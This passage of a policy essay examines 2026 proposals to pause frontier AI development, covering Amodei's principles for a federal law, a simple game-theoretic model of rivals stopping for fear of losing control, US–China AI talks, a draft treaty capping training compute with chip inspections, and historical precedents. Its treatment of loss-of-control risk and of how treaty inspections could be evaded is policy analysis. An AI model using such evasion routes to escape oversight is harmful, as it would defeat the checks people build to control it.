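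In a second round of statements on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them as compulsory risk assessments, outside audits, embedded evaluators, safety standards that rise with a model's abilities, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. Under such a law, the authorities could block training or release. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. Even a 90-day wait would allow about four generations of models a year, so it would limit the pace of development but not end it.

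OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went somewhat further the same day, proposing shared limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Such a limit could lead developers to abandon one kind of system if nobody ever proved the safeguards. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes the limits as flexible, which suggests that the companies expect to raise them.

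Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) points out that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford its fixed costs and small ones could not. His objection has some force against audits and embedded evaluators, but much less against a ban on frontier training, which would hurt the largest companies most.

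### Whether fear of the technology could be enough

AI developers worry most about losing control of what they build, and the weapons cases have no close parallel to this. Chang Hsien-yi feared that a Taiwanese bomb would provoke China, not that it would act on its own. According to Ya Libnan, many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think it is no longer safe to release their strongest models, and some want to stop training new ones.

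A simple example shows when such a fear would lead two rival countries to stop. Suppose that winning the race is worth W to the winner, that losing it costs the loser something, and that there is a chance p that whoever finishes loses control of the system, at a cost of C to both. If the other side is going to continue anyway, a country gains nothing by stopping, since it faces the same danger and loses the race as well. If the other side stops, carrying on alone is worth

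(1 − p)W − pC

and a country does better to stop when p is greater than W/(W + C). If losing control is ten times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Two governments that both put the danger at 20% could keep an agreement to stop, provided each could see that the other was keeping it. A government that puts the danger at 2% will continue whatever its rival does.

Amodei rejects the example's assumption that the danger is the same whoever builds the system. He argues that the risk depends heavily on the developers' choices, so a careful developer that stopped might leave the work to careless ones. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. But he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently" about whether AI can be built safely, "we would stop". He does not say in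 that passage what would change his mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how many years of safety work remain. A domestic slowdown might be enough for one or two years of work, but ten years would require an agreement with China.

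### The money and the benefits

Argentina could not afford the Condor II, but frontier AI companies can raise enormous sums from investors who expect the technology to keep improving. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, the most in history according to UA.News. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced the six-week delay, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Investors evidently did not mind a short delay, but they would mind an announcement that there would be no next model.

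Ordinary users would lose something if frontier AI development ended, which was hardly true when a missile was cancelled. Mowshowitz reports that in November Anthropic's Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpoge, proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A halt that left existing models running would preserve their present uses but give up later discoveries, including the medical advances that first drew Amodei into the field. Nobody can say how large those discoveries would be. A government that stopped development would have to defend that loss to its voters for years.

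Companies have sometimes accepted commercial losses. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. But Anthropic eventually released it. The rewards that worked on Argentina or Libya, such as trade, credit and international acceptance, are no incentive to a firm that already has them. A law that bound every competitor would be worth more to such a firm, which is presumably why the companies keep asking for one.

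### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American government could stop American developers by law, but no other country has the leverage over the United States that the United States had over South Korea or Taiwan. China can threaten to withhold rare earth minerals and the United States can threaten to withhold chips, but neither threat seems large enough to make the other country give up AI. The most valuable thing either country could offer the other is to stop its own AI development too.

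The United States and China have not discussed this in public. Their officials held a first AI dialogue in September as part of the two countries' trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments then announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

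President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue. Neither side seems to have announced any results by early December.

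In Shenzhen Trump also said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, which he called "almost completely good". A president who believes that would not consider the danger nearly great enough to justify stopping. Xi has called for more cooperation. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he wants open-source AI to spread, especially to developing countries, which would make a halt harder. Some American politicians do want to stop, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. In several of the weapons cases a new leader reversed the old policy, so Trump's views do not determine what the United States will do after his presidency.

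### How a halt could work

The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, well below what the largest models of 2025 needed. Owners of any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to move it to a site where inspectors could monitor it.

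The two limits work together. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the banned total. A cheat would therefore have to assemble hundreds of chips in secret. That is a more promising basis for inspection than weapons inspectors had with centrifuges, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and the largest data centres use so much power and cooling that satellites can find them.

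But a fixed limit on computing weakens as methods improve. If researchers find ways to train an equally good model with a third of the computing each year, then after two years the permitted amount will do what once took nine times as much. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as training, but research is much harder to inspect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes rules under which staff at AI companies could keep serving existing models but could not do research on making models more capable. Inspectors would have to tell the two apart, and the paper leaves open where to draw the line between them. Scientists in Taiwan simulated nuclear explosions on computers while inspectors were monitoring only nuclear material, and a few researchers testing ideas on small models would be at least as hard to catch.

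Under the draft treaty, countries would start enforcement with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a program. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty could fail if some countries never join or if members cheat with state backing. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures. The dialogue between Washington and Beijing could become one such measure, though so far it has not limited what either country may train.

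### How quickly developers could restart

OpenAI resumed training 11 days after stopping, with its staff, chips and data still in place. A halt that left data centres running existing models would remain almost as easy to reverse, because many of the same chips can serve customers or train a new model. In the weapons cases, foreign governments had months to act between discovering a restart and its completion. If an AI restart took days, inspectors would have to detect it within hours, so they would have to monitor the chips continuously. Taiwan's 1977 promises left its reactor running and did not last, but the reactor's closure in 1988 did. Similarly, dismantling the largest clusters would do more to make an AI halt last than any promise about their use, but it would also take away services that people already depend on.

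Millions of people can copy open-weight models, and the main training methods have been published, much as the British reactor design that North Korea followed was. A halt could not recall those methods or remove the abilities of models already in circulation. It could still keep stronger models from appearing, because copying an old model does not provide the computing power needed to train a better one. Copied weights are therefore a strong objection to eliminating advanced AI but a weaker one to halting further development.

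Governments could also withdraw from an agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) covers withdrawal as one of its two subjects, citing the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Russia's 2023 suspension of New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues intend their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Members would be left to argue about when that point had been reached, and some would have a strong commercial reason to decide that it had.

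### Nuclear weapons or some other precedent

Many writers think nuclear weapons are the wrong comparison. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British research institute, argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that AI lacks the physical material that nuclear inspectors can measure and track. Mauricio Baker partly answers them in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He concludes that if AI development relies on thousands of specialised chips, verification could become about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control, but only if governments prepare the methods and institutions in advance. Baker seems right about large training runs, and Afina and Lewis about research and small models. The comparison is weakest on demand, because AI companies sell to millions of customers, a market plutonium never had.

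Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, looks at a wider range of technologies in *Paths Untaken* (2022). He argues that governments and scientists have held back from technologies more often than people assume, so AI development should not be treated as inevitable. That is a useful correction, but demand for the technology varied widely among the examples. Human reproductive cloning has stayed off limits in most countries, where few people want it and it earns almost nothing. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969 because his advisers saw little military use for it. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its own program. The treaty had no inspectors who could have found it.

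The pause that most resembles those of 2026 began in 1974, when leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. They met at Asilomar, California, the next year to agree on precautions, and most of the work resumed under safety rules. The scientists who called for the halt wanted to continue their work, and the halt ended once they were satisfied that they could do so safely.
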